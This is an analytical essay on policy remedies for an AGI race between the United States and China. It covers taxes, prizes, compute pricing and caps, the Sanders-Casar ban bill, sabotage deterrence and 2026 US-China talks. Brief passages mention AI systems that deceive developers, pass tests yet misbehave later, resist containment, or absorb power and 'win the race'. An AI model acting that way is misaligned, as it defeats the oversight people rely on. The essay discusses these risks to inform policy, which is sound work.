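Governments paid for the atomic bomb and were its only customers. If Washington had canceled the Manhattan Project in 1944, nobody else would have kept the factories running. Private companies pay for most AI development and sell the results, so they would probably continue even if every government lost interest in AGI. If an AI build-up continues after the fear of a rival fades, that is therefore much weaker evidence of a race than it was at Los Alamos.

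AI is also harder to count than missiles were. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights, and within about a year such pictures had largely settled the argument about missiles. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate for the Horinger data center, by contrast, left a wide range, and photographs can't show how good the models inside are. But anyone can test the models that companies release, while the CIA could not test Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI does not yet have the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. An "AGI gap" would most likely arise over unreleased models, which outsiders can only guess about.

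Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI race, and only one of them, losing control of the technology itself, has no precedent in earlier arms races. The United States could leave its surplus Minuteman missiles in their silos. They were expensive and dangerous, but they did not act on their own. If it rushed to build AGI because it had overestimated China, it might find the AGI harder to set aside when it discovered the mistake.

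## Remedies one government can adopt

A government that fears AGI will be rushed can try to change what its own companies do without waiting for other countries to agree. In 2020, Naudé and Dimitri proposed four ways to do this: taxing the winner of the AGI race, offering a second prize, buying AI with public money and reforming patent law. They also considered a ban on AGI work but thought it infeasible.

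The contest model gives a rough idea of what these policies would do. In the earlier example, the leading team's highest possible chance of success (a) was 0.4, the difficulty of the research (b) was 0.1, and the cost of each unit of investment (c) was 1. With a prize worth 1 and no government policy, the team invests 0.3 and has a 30% chance of building AGI.

### A tax on unfriendly AGI

Whoever built AGI would pay the tax, at a rate that depended on how friendly the government judged the AGI to be. In a simple version, the government would give it a score from 0 to 1, and the rate would fall from 100% at a score of 0 to nothing at a score of 1. A team that expects to pay a rate t keeps only 1 − t of the prize, so it invests

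x = (1 − t)·a/c − b

At a rate of 50%, the leader invests 0.1 instead of 0.3, and its chance of building AGI falls to 20%. At 75% or more, it would lose money on any investment, so it stops investing.

A flat tax would have the same effect, but linking the rate to friendliness could also change which team competes, though Naudé and Dimitri do not work this out. Suppose a careless team has a unit cost of 1 and expects a score of 0.5, while a careful team has a unit cost of 1.5 and expects a score of 0.9. Without a tax, their competition coefficients are 0.30 and 0.17, so only the careless team invests. With the linked tax, the coefficients are 0.10 and 0.14, so only the careful team invests.

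This depends on a score that nobody yet knows how to calculate, since a system could pass every test and still behave badly later. If officials could not tell the two teams' systems apart and both teams expected to pay 50%, the careless team would again be the only one to invest. The tax also comes due after somebody has built AGI, and an AGI unfriendly enough to deserve a 100% rate would pose more serious problems for the government than collecting the money.

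Companies can also move, or shift their profits to a country with lower taxes. Naudé and Dimitri accept this and say that governments would ultimately have to coordinate taxes worldwide. They think this may not be urgent in the short term, because only a handful of countries do most of the advanced research. But those countries include the United States and China, so agreement would not be easy even among so few.

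Even if no company moves, a foreign rival can take the leader's place. The rival in the earlier example, with a coefficient of 0.2, stayed out only because the leader invested more than 0.2. A tax above 25% that applies only to the leader lowers the leader's coefficient below 0.2. The leader then drops out, and the rival invests 0.2 and has a 20% chance of building AGI.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a sovereign wealth fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The tax would share out wealth that the companies have already created. It would do little to slow them down unless they expected Congress to tax them again, and it would not reward careful companies over careless ones.

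### A second prize

Naudé and Dimitri's second prize would go to teams that produce an advanced AI but not a dominant one. If this prize is worth 0.25 and the leader's highest chance of winning it is 0.4, the prize adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 to the leader's coefficient. The leader then invests 0.4, and its chance of building AGI rises to 32%.

The tax and the second prize therefore work against each other. Naudé and Dimitri point out that a tax is mathematically a second prize with the sign reversed, and this prize has the same effect on investment as a 25% subsidy for building AGI. Yet they recommend both policies. The table shows what happens in the example if the tax applies to AGI but not to the second prize.

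| Policy | Investment | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 30% |
| 50% tax | 0.1 | 20% |
| 75% tax | 0 | 0% |
| Second prize | 0.4 | 32% |
| 50% tax and second prize | 0.2 | 27% |
| 75% tax and second prize | 0.1 | 20% |

In the last row, the second prize restarts a project that the tax had stopped.

Naudé and Dimitri's model does not support their claim that a second prize would make AGI safer by reducing the number of teams that can afford to compete, by increasing investment, or both. In the model, unless teams tie, only one invests whether or not there is a second prize, and investment affects the chance of building AGI but not its friendliness. Elsewhere in the article, they acknowledge that a second prize makes AGI more likely and public control more urgent.

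The claim could still be true if some of the extra money went into safety. If half of all AGIs would be unfriendly, the chance of an unfriendly AGI is 15% without the prize and 16% with it. The prize would reduce the danger if the extra investment lowered the unfriendly share from 50% to below about 47%. That is a small improvement, but the model includes nothing that would produce it.

Armstrong and colleagues' model provides a better argument for paying runners-up. Teams in the model cut corners because losing is so much worse than winning, and paying the losers would narrow that gap. In one of the earlier two-team examples, halving the gap removed the risk of disaster. The payment would have this effect only if the government made it conditional on the winner's AGI working safely, a condition that Naudé and Dimitri's prize lacks.

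Governments that offer prizes for AI research usually want faster progress. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would set up "grand challenge" competitions for researchers, along with national testbeds meant to accelerate breakthroughs.

### Public procurement and patents

In public procurement, the government pays for the AI and attaches conditions to the contract. Naudé and Dimitri suggest it as a practical way to supply the second prize, so in their model it speeds up the work, as the prize does. Its advantages come from factors the model leaves out.

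A government contract could limit an AI's autonomy, forbid it to have goals of its own or require its developer to run it in a virtual world first. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the virtual-world idea but doubted that the confinement would hold. The government could also favor AI that helps workers over AI that replaces them, or make competitors cooperate, as the European Union's "innovation partnerships" are meant to do. Naudé and Dimitri say that doing this with AGI would in essence nationalize it. They prefer a coalition of governments to private companies because they consider AGI a public good that a single successful effort could supply to everyone.

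A buyer can impose such conditions only if the seller needs the buyer's money. The Defense Department's AI budget request for 2024 was less than 1% of what the largest data center companies spent on capital projects that year. An AI company that disliked the government's terms could sell to somebody else. Procurement would influence companies much more if they ran short of private money, or if the government also restricted what they could do outside the contract.

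The patent proposal starts from the possibility that an AGI could invent things itself. If its owner could patent all its inventions, the first company to build AGI would gain an enormous advantage. Naudé and Dimitri say that this protection would raise the return on investment and attract more teams, but they leave the details to future research. In their basic contest, patent protection would only make the leading team invest more. Denying patents would work like a tax. If it halved the value of the prize, the leader would invest 0.1, as it does under the 50% tax.

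Patent reform would be easier to administer because officials would not have to score friendliness, but for the same reason it would not reward a careful team. It would also matter least to someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, because a company that could dominate every rival would have little need for patents.

### Making compute cheaper or dearer

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a 50% tax has the same effect on investment as doubling the cost of research, so a government could slow the leader just as much by making compute more expensive. But developers also use compute for safety research, so slower work is not always safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) works out when a higher price improves safety.

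Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s depend on the compute spent on each, X_p and X_s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α / p^θ

Here, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, while α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone.

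If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety odds are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). The odds fall if θ is greater than α/β, because the extra performance does more harm than the extra safety work does good. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. If θ is below α/β, cheaper compute is safer.

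When α and β are both 0.5, more compute reduces safety if θ is above 1 and improves it if θ is below 1. At θ = 1.5, doubling all compute lowers the odds of safety by 16%, so a government that wants safety should make compute more expensive. At θ = 0.5, doubling all compute raises the odds by 19%, so making it more expensive would be a mistake.

Nobody has measured θ for systems close to AGI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which is mildly encouraging. The difficulty Anthropic and OpenAI have had in containing their most powerful unreleased models is discouraging. Neither is close to a measurement of θ, so a general tax or subsidy on compute would be something of a gamble.

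A government might instead subsidize compute for one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other developers can no longer compete, so the subsidized one can stop worrying about speed and spend its compute on safety.

A small subsidy can make AI development less safe, even if it goes to a careful developer. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers who disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and found that it was often safer to subsidize the less worried one. Helping the cautious developer leads its rival to take less care over safety in order to keep up, and the cautious one may not be able to make up for that. When the developers instead disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, subsidizing the one that thinks it is harder is reliably better only if they disagree a great deal and only the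 winner can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. The result about large subsidies also assumes that better performance is useful only for winning. A company that earns more from customers whenever its model improves would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

This approach also requires someone who can set prices for every developer, and no national government can. An American subsidy large enough to make Chinese companies give up would look to Beijing much like the Manhattan Project for AGI that the congressional commission recommended. China could respond with its own subsidy, which would leave the developers close together again.

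### A national ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and released the bill later that month. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing other advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

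The ban covers AGI, on most definitions of the term, as well as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The bill also bans any system with one or more of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, to deceive people, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason points out that the sponsors' own press release attributes some of these traits to current models, so the bill would apparently outlaw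 systems that companies already use. This is a strong objection to the drafting, because Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and presents the ban as preventing something that does not yet exist.

The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March. That bill, which went to a committee, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed safeguards. It would limit compute more directly, without requiring a definition of superintelligence, but it would also delay data centers that serve ordinary customers.

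The best argument for a national ban is that it would bind every American company at once. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone partly because it worried about less careful American competitors, and a ban would remove that worry. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors say they are holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to the companies' past statements that they would stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

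The law would not bind Chinese companies, though. Gary Marcus, a critic of scaling, wrote on the day of the announcement that a permanent ban by one country was "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to test for superhuman ability. He was open to a temporary pause, even for several years, and preferred a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre that would let developers build more capable general systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them.

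"Guarantee" is too strong, because a halt in the United States would probably slow Chinese developers as well. They rent American chips abroad and train partly on the answers of American models. But they are only months behind on public tests, and a permanent ban would give them enough time to catch up.

In the contest model, if the government bans the leader's project, the foreign rival invests 0.2. The chance that anyone builds AGI falls from 30% to 20%, but the rival's chance rises from zero to 20%. Someone who thinks AGI is equally dangerous in anyone's hands should therefore support the ban, while someone who thinks the rival's AGI would be more than one and a half times as harmful as the leader's should oppose it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how two people who both fear AGI can disagree about a national ban.

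Some AI company leaders have said they would accept restraint if others did too. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Dario Amodei said something similar about slowing down. These promises are easy to make while no such agreement exists. Sanders agrees that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation with China, and his bill would make international agreements and export controls part of US policy. Campaigners are also seeking a ban in Britain, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google could respond to a ban by moving the work to California.

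In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would leave most commercial uses of AI alone and target the process most likely to turn a short lead into a decisive one. But the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Since AI already helps developers with their research, a narrower ban would have to specify how much of that help is allowed.

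## Remedies that need agreement or deterrence between states

A national tax or ban leaves foreign rivals free to continue. To slow them down too, a government has to reach an agreement with them or threaten them, and both are easier if it can see what they are doing. If AGI takes enormous amounts of compute, a rival has to buy and house hundreds of thousands of chips, which is much easier to detect than research that depends only on a clever idea. The belief that spending enough on compute will produce AGI makes a race attractive, but if that belief is true, the race is also easier to control.

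### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for governing AI through compute. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to deliver, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Officials can count chips and measure their computing power. Only a few companies can design the best chips, make them, or build the machines that print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

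The last reason has weakened since 2024. Huawei now makes AI chips in large numbers, though they are well behind Nvidia's, so the United States and its allies could not enforce a worldwide limit through their own suppliers alone. Sastry and colleagues warned that controls on compute would encourage countries to evade them or build separate supply chains. American export controls seem to have encouraged both, so using chips to hold China back may have made it harder to use them to verify an agreement with China.

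### How a cap on training compute would work

A cap would forbid training runs above a certain size. The United States and China could, for example, set it at 10^27 operations. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but exceeding it only triggered a reporting requirement.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might average 40% of that during training. A run of 10^27 operations would therefore take about 29 million chip-days. Huawei's Horinger campus, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, would need almost a year, while Colossus 2 in Tennessee could finish the run in 25 days.

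The governments would also have to agree on which compute counts toward the cap. If the cap covered only pretraining, a developer could stop pretraining just below it and put the rest of its compute into reinforcement learning. It could also train a model on the outputs of several other models, each under the cap. A sensible rule would count all the compute that went into a model, including the compute used to generate its training data, but that total is harder to check than the size of a single training run.

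An agreement would also require declarations. Chipmakers would enter every advanced chip in an international registry, and owners would report where their chips were and when they sold them. Developers would declare the location and expected size of each large training run before starting it. Cloud companies would separately report the computing power they had rented out, so that inspectors could check the developers' declarations against these reports. Sastry and colleagues propose both a registry and required reporting.

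Smuggled chips would be an immediate problem for a chip registry. ChinaTalk estimates that China has smuggled in the equivalent of about 450,000 H100s. If a developer gathered them in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about two months. A registry that left these chips out would be nearly useless, but to include them, China would have to admit to having them, and their owners would want the United States to promise not to punish them.

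Small sites are fairly easy to check. The number of chips and the time available limit how much computing a site can do, so inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run by counting the chips and measuring the electricity, without learning what the computers were doing. At a large site, inspectors have to find out whether the chips were training one huge model or answering millions of customers.

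Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether developers are following rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick some snapshots and ask the developer to prove which run had produced them. A developer with an undeclared run would have snapshots it could not explain. The method also requires monitoring the supply of chips, because inspectors can't check snapshots from chips they don't know about.

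Governments could also build the limit into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss restricting how chips connect to one another, since training a very large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky run before the chips will carry it out. Some of the ideas in their paper were already in trials in 2024, while others still needed basic research.

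Inspections do not have to be perfect. In one example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, cheating was worthwhile only if AGI was more likely than not to arrive before the other country could respond. Inspecting Horinger every few months might therefore be enough, but Colossus 2 could complete a forbidden run between monthly visits. Governments might still refuse inspections, because inspectors could learn commercial secrets and a list of data centers could be used to choose targets for an attack. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help to monitor arms control agreements, but this would come too late for an agreement meant to prevent AGI.

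### Closing the route to AGI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to use caps to prevent AGI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", his term for systems that lack part of this combination, and thinks it could supply most of the benefits people want.

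Aguirre would cap the compute used to run AI as well as the compute used to train it. A cap on training alone would miss the large gains that models now get from reasoning for longer. He would write the caps into law and build them into chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Anyone who developed a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for the harm it did, even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. He thinks countries can start with oversight and liability at home, but that containing AI in the longer term will take international agreements.

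The caps act on the third link of the chain from belief to arms race. A government could still believe that scaling leads to AGI, but it could not act on that belief by starting a training run. Aguirre also disputes the second link, the belief that the first to build AGI gains a lasting advantage. He argues that AGI would absorb power instead of giving it to its owner, so the AI would win the race. He goes too far in calling such a system inherently uncontrollable, since nobody has yet tried to control one. But a serious chance that he is right would be reason enough for a cap, and a government that agreed with him would have much less reason to break it.

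A moratorium is simpler because every developer stops. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if they did not. The leading developers carried on, and governments did not stop them. The letter offered no way for a company that paused to know whether its competitors had paused too.

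An agreement could also proceed in stages. The two countries might register their chips, then declare their large training runs, and accept a cap only after inspections had worked for a year or two. Neither would have to give up much before it had reason to trust the other's declarations. This would avoid the 1946 quarrel over whether disarmament or inspection should come first, but people who expect AGI within a year or two would say there isn't enough time for it.

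According to Rendall and colleagues, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse think that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless there is a collective agreement to slow down. In 2026 MacAskill proposed an international convention. Such a convention would act mainly on the fourth link, in which rivals respond in kind, by giving governments another way to respond. It would probably work best if governments agreed on the rules before any country had a decisive lead, since a country with such a lead will be reluctant to bargain it away.

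### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

The main objection to all compute limits is that developers keep finding ways to get better performance from less hardware. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of their approach. By some estimates, the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved every eight months, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at that rate since 1945.

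Earlier estimates put the halving time at six to eight months. In experiments with small models, Patel and Han found a 44-fold gain over six years, or a halving about every 13 months. The table shows how many times more a fixed amount of compute could achieve at each rate. The last row assumes that AI's help with research doubles the pace of the eight-month estimate, roughly the speedup METR found for Anthropic's overall progress on well-specified tasks.

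| Compute needed halves every | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 1.9 times | 6.6 times | 23 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 181 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times | about 33,000 times |

At the eight-month rate, a developer that kept to a cap of 10^27 operations for three years could train a model that would have needed 2.3 × 10^28 operations at the start. These rates mostly describe pretraining, so better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning could weaken the cap further. But developers also need compute to find better methods, so a cap would probably slow that work, though nobody has measured by how much.

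Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, they would have to cut the cap from 10^27 operations to about 5.5 × 10^24 over five years. A run at the original cap takes about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run at the new cap would take about 1,600 for the same period. The world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to find a run using one ten-thousandth of the total. Compute would no longer be easy to detect, and that ease of detection was one of the main reasons for controlling it.

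A fixed cap would still slow progress considerably. Developers have been increasing the compute used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year, while better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result every six to eight months. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing compute 11- to 20-fold a year. If the cap stopped compute growth and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at between two-fifths and half of its former pace, counting each tenfold gain as an equal step. Two years of progress would then take four or five years. The delay would be useful if governments used it for something lasting, such as better inspections or safety research, but it would not permanently prevent AGI.

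States could cap how well pretrained models predict text instead of capping compute, a proposal that Larsen, Lifland and Westover have analyzed. This cap would not loosen as pretraining improved. But inspectors would need access to the models, which companies and governments guard more closely than the number of their chips. The cap may also come too late if further training alone can now produce superhuman AI researchers.

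### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that does not depend on a treaty. They argue that if one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centers if those failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Two months before the paper came out, Wang had run an advertisement saying that America must win the AI war.

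The proposal weakens the second link. A government that expects its rivals to wreck its AGI project cannot expect a lasting advantage from being first, even if it is sure that scaling works.

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI program, and they consider open attacks between nuclear powers unlikely. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. They also cite several responses to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

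The larger the prize for winning, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a country from accelerating. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, a country that accelerates alone gains an advantage worth 2 and brings on a harm of 1. If sabotage cancels the advantage but not the harm, accelerating stops being worthwhile once sabotage has a better than even chance of success. If the winner's prize rises from 10 to 100, the advantage is worth 24.5, and sabotage has to succeed about 96% of the time. So if governments think AGI will be more decisive, they will want to threaten sabotage more, but the threat is less likely to deter anyone. Threatening to retaliate in other ways would lower the required success rate, but it would also make war more likely.

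Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is unmistakable, but an AI that has begun to improve itself might run in the same data centers that served customers the day before, and developers can keep copies of its weights elsewhere. A government that waited for proof could act too late, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking an ordinary commercial project. The threat of sabotage would make overestimating a rival, as the United States did with the missile gap, far more dangerous.

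### Joint safety research

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on AI safety both alone and with other countries. Safety research that everyone can use would help whoever reaches AGI first. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this would raise the constant A, which measures how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Doubling A would raise the odds of avoiding a disaster from 3 to 1 (75%) to 6 to 1 (86%), as long as developers did not respond by putting more compute into performance, which they might do in a close race.

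Joint research would therefore reduce the damage from a race more directly than it would slow one. It could also weaken the fourth link if it gave scientists in each country a better idea of what the other was building. Choosing what to share is difficult because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also a better product and a more useful weapon. Tests for whether a model deceives its developers seem better to share first.

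### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the Washington summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with its next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the two governments had not agreed to negotiate about AI far more capable than people.

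Both governments confirmed the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

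The channel was still under development in November. In remarks the US Treasury released on November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not say when it would start or how the two countries would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He said they also planned to exchange good practices for evaluating models and testing them before release. That plan is the closest they have come to joint safety work, but the exchange had not begun.

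After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the account comes from one American official, in a television interview, and that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

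None of these steps limits anyone's compute or training runs. The incident channel depends on each country reporting its own accidents, so it could prevent a misunderstanding but not reveal a secret AGI project. Bessent said that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies must keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). The Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips for China three days before the presidents met.

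These talks do show that both governments see some of the same risks and are willing to discuss them while they compete. A chip registry or a cap on training would have to begin with conversations like these. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Changing the story

Some critics of the AI race want people to stop calling it a race. If talking about a race helps cause one, as Arbel and Tokson suggest, people might interrupt the fourth link by dropping the word, while giving up almost nothing. Katja Grace made the case in *Time* in 2023, in an article titled "AI is not an arms race".

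There is very little evidence that this works. The closest thing to a test is GovAI's 2018 survey experiment, but every participant had heard about an arms race, and the participants were ordinary Americans, who do not set AI budgets.

The missile gap is a discouraging precedent for trying to slow an arms race by correcting false beliefs about a rival. American officials learned that any gap was in their favor and still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Similarly, Chinese official documents rarely mention AGI, but this has not reassured Americans who want to race China to it.

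On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", a change that was not meant to ease tensions. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of an era of super intelligence. China accepted the new term at the September summit and agreed to a dialogue under that name, even though the label makes ordinary chatbots sound like steps toward dominance. This suggests that words alone have little influence on rivals. Chinese officials presumably pay more attention to American chip rules and data centers than to the name, so a calmer vocabulary would be more convincing if it came with something they could verify.
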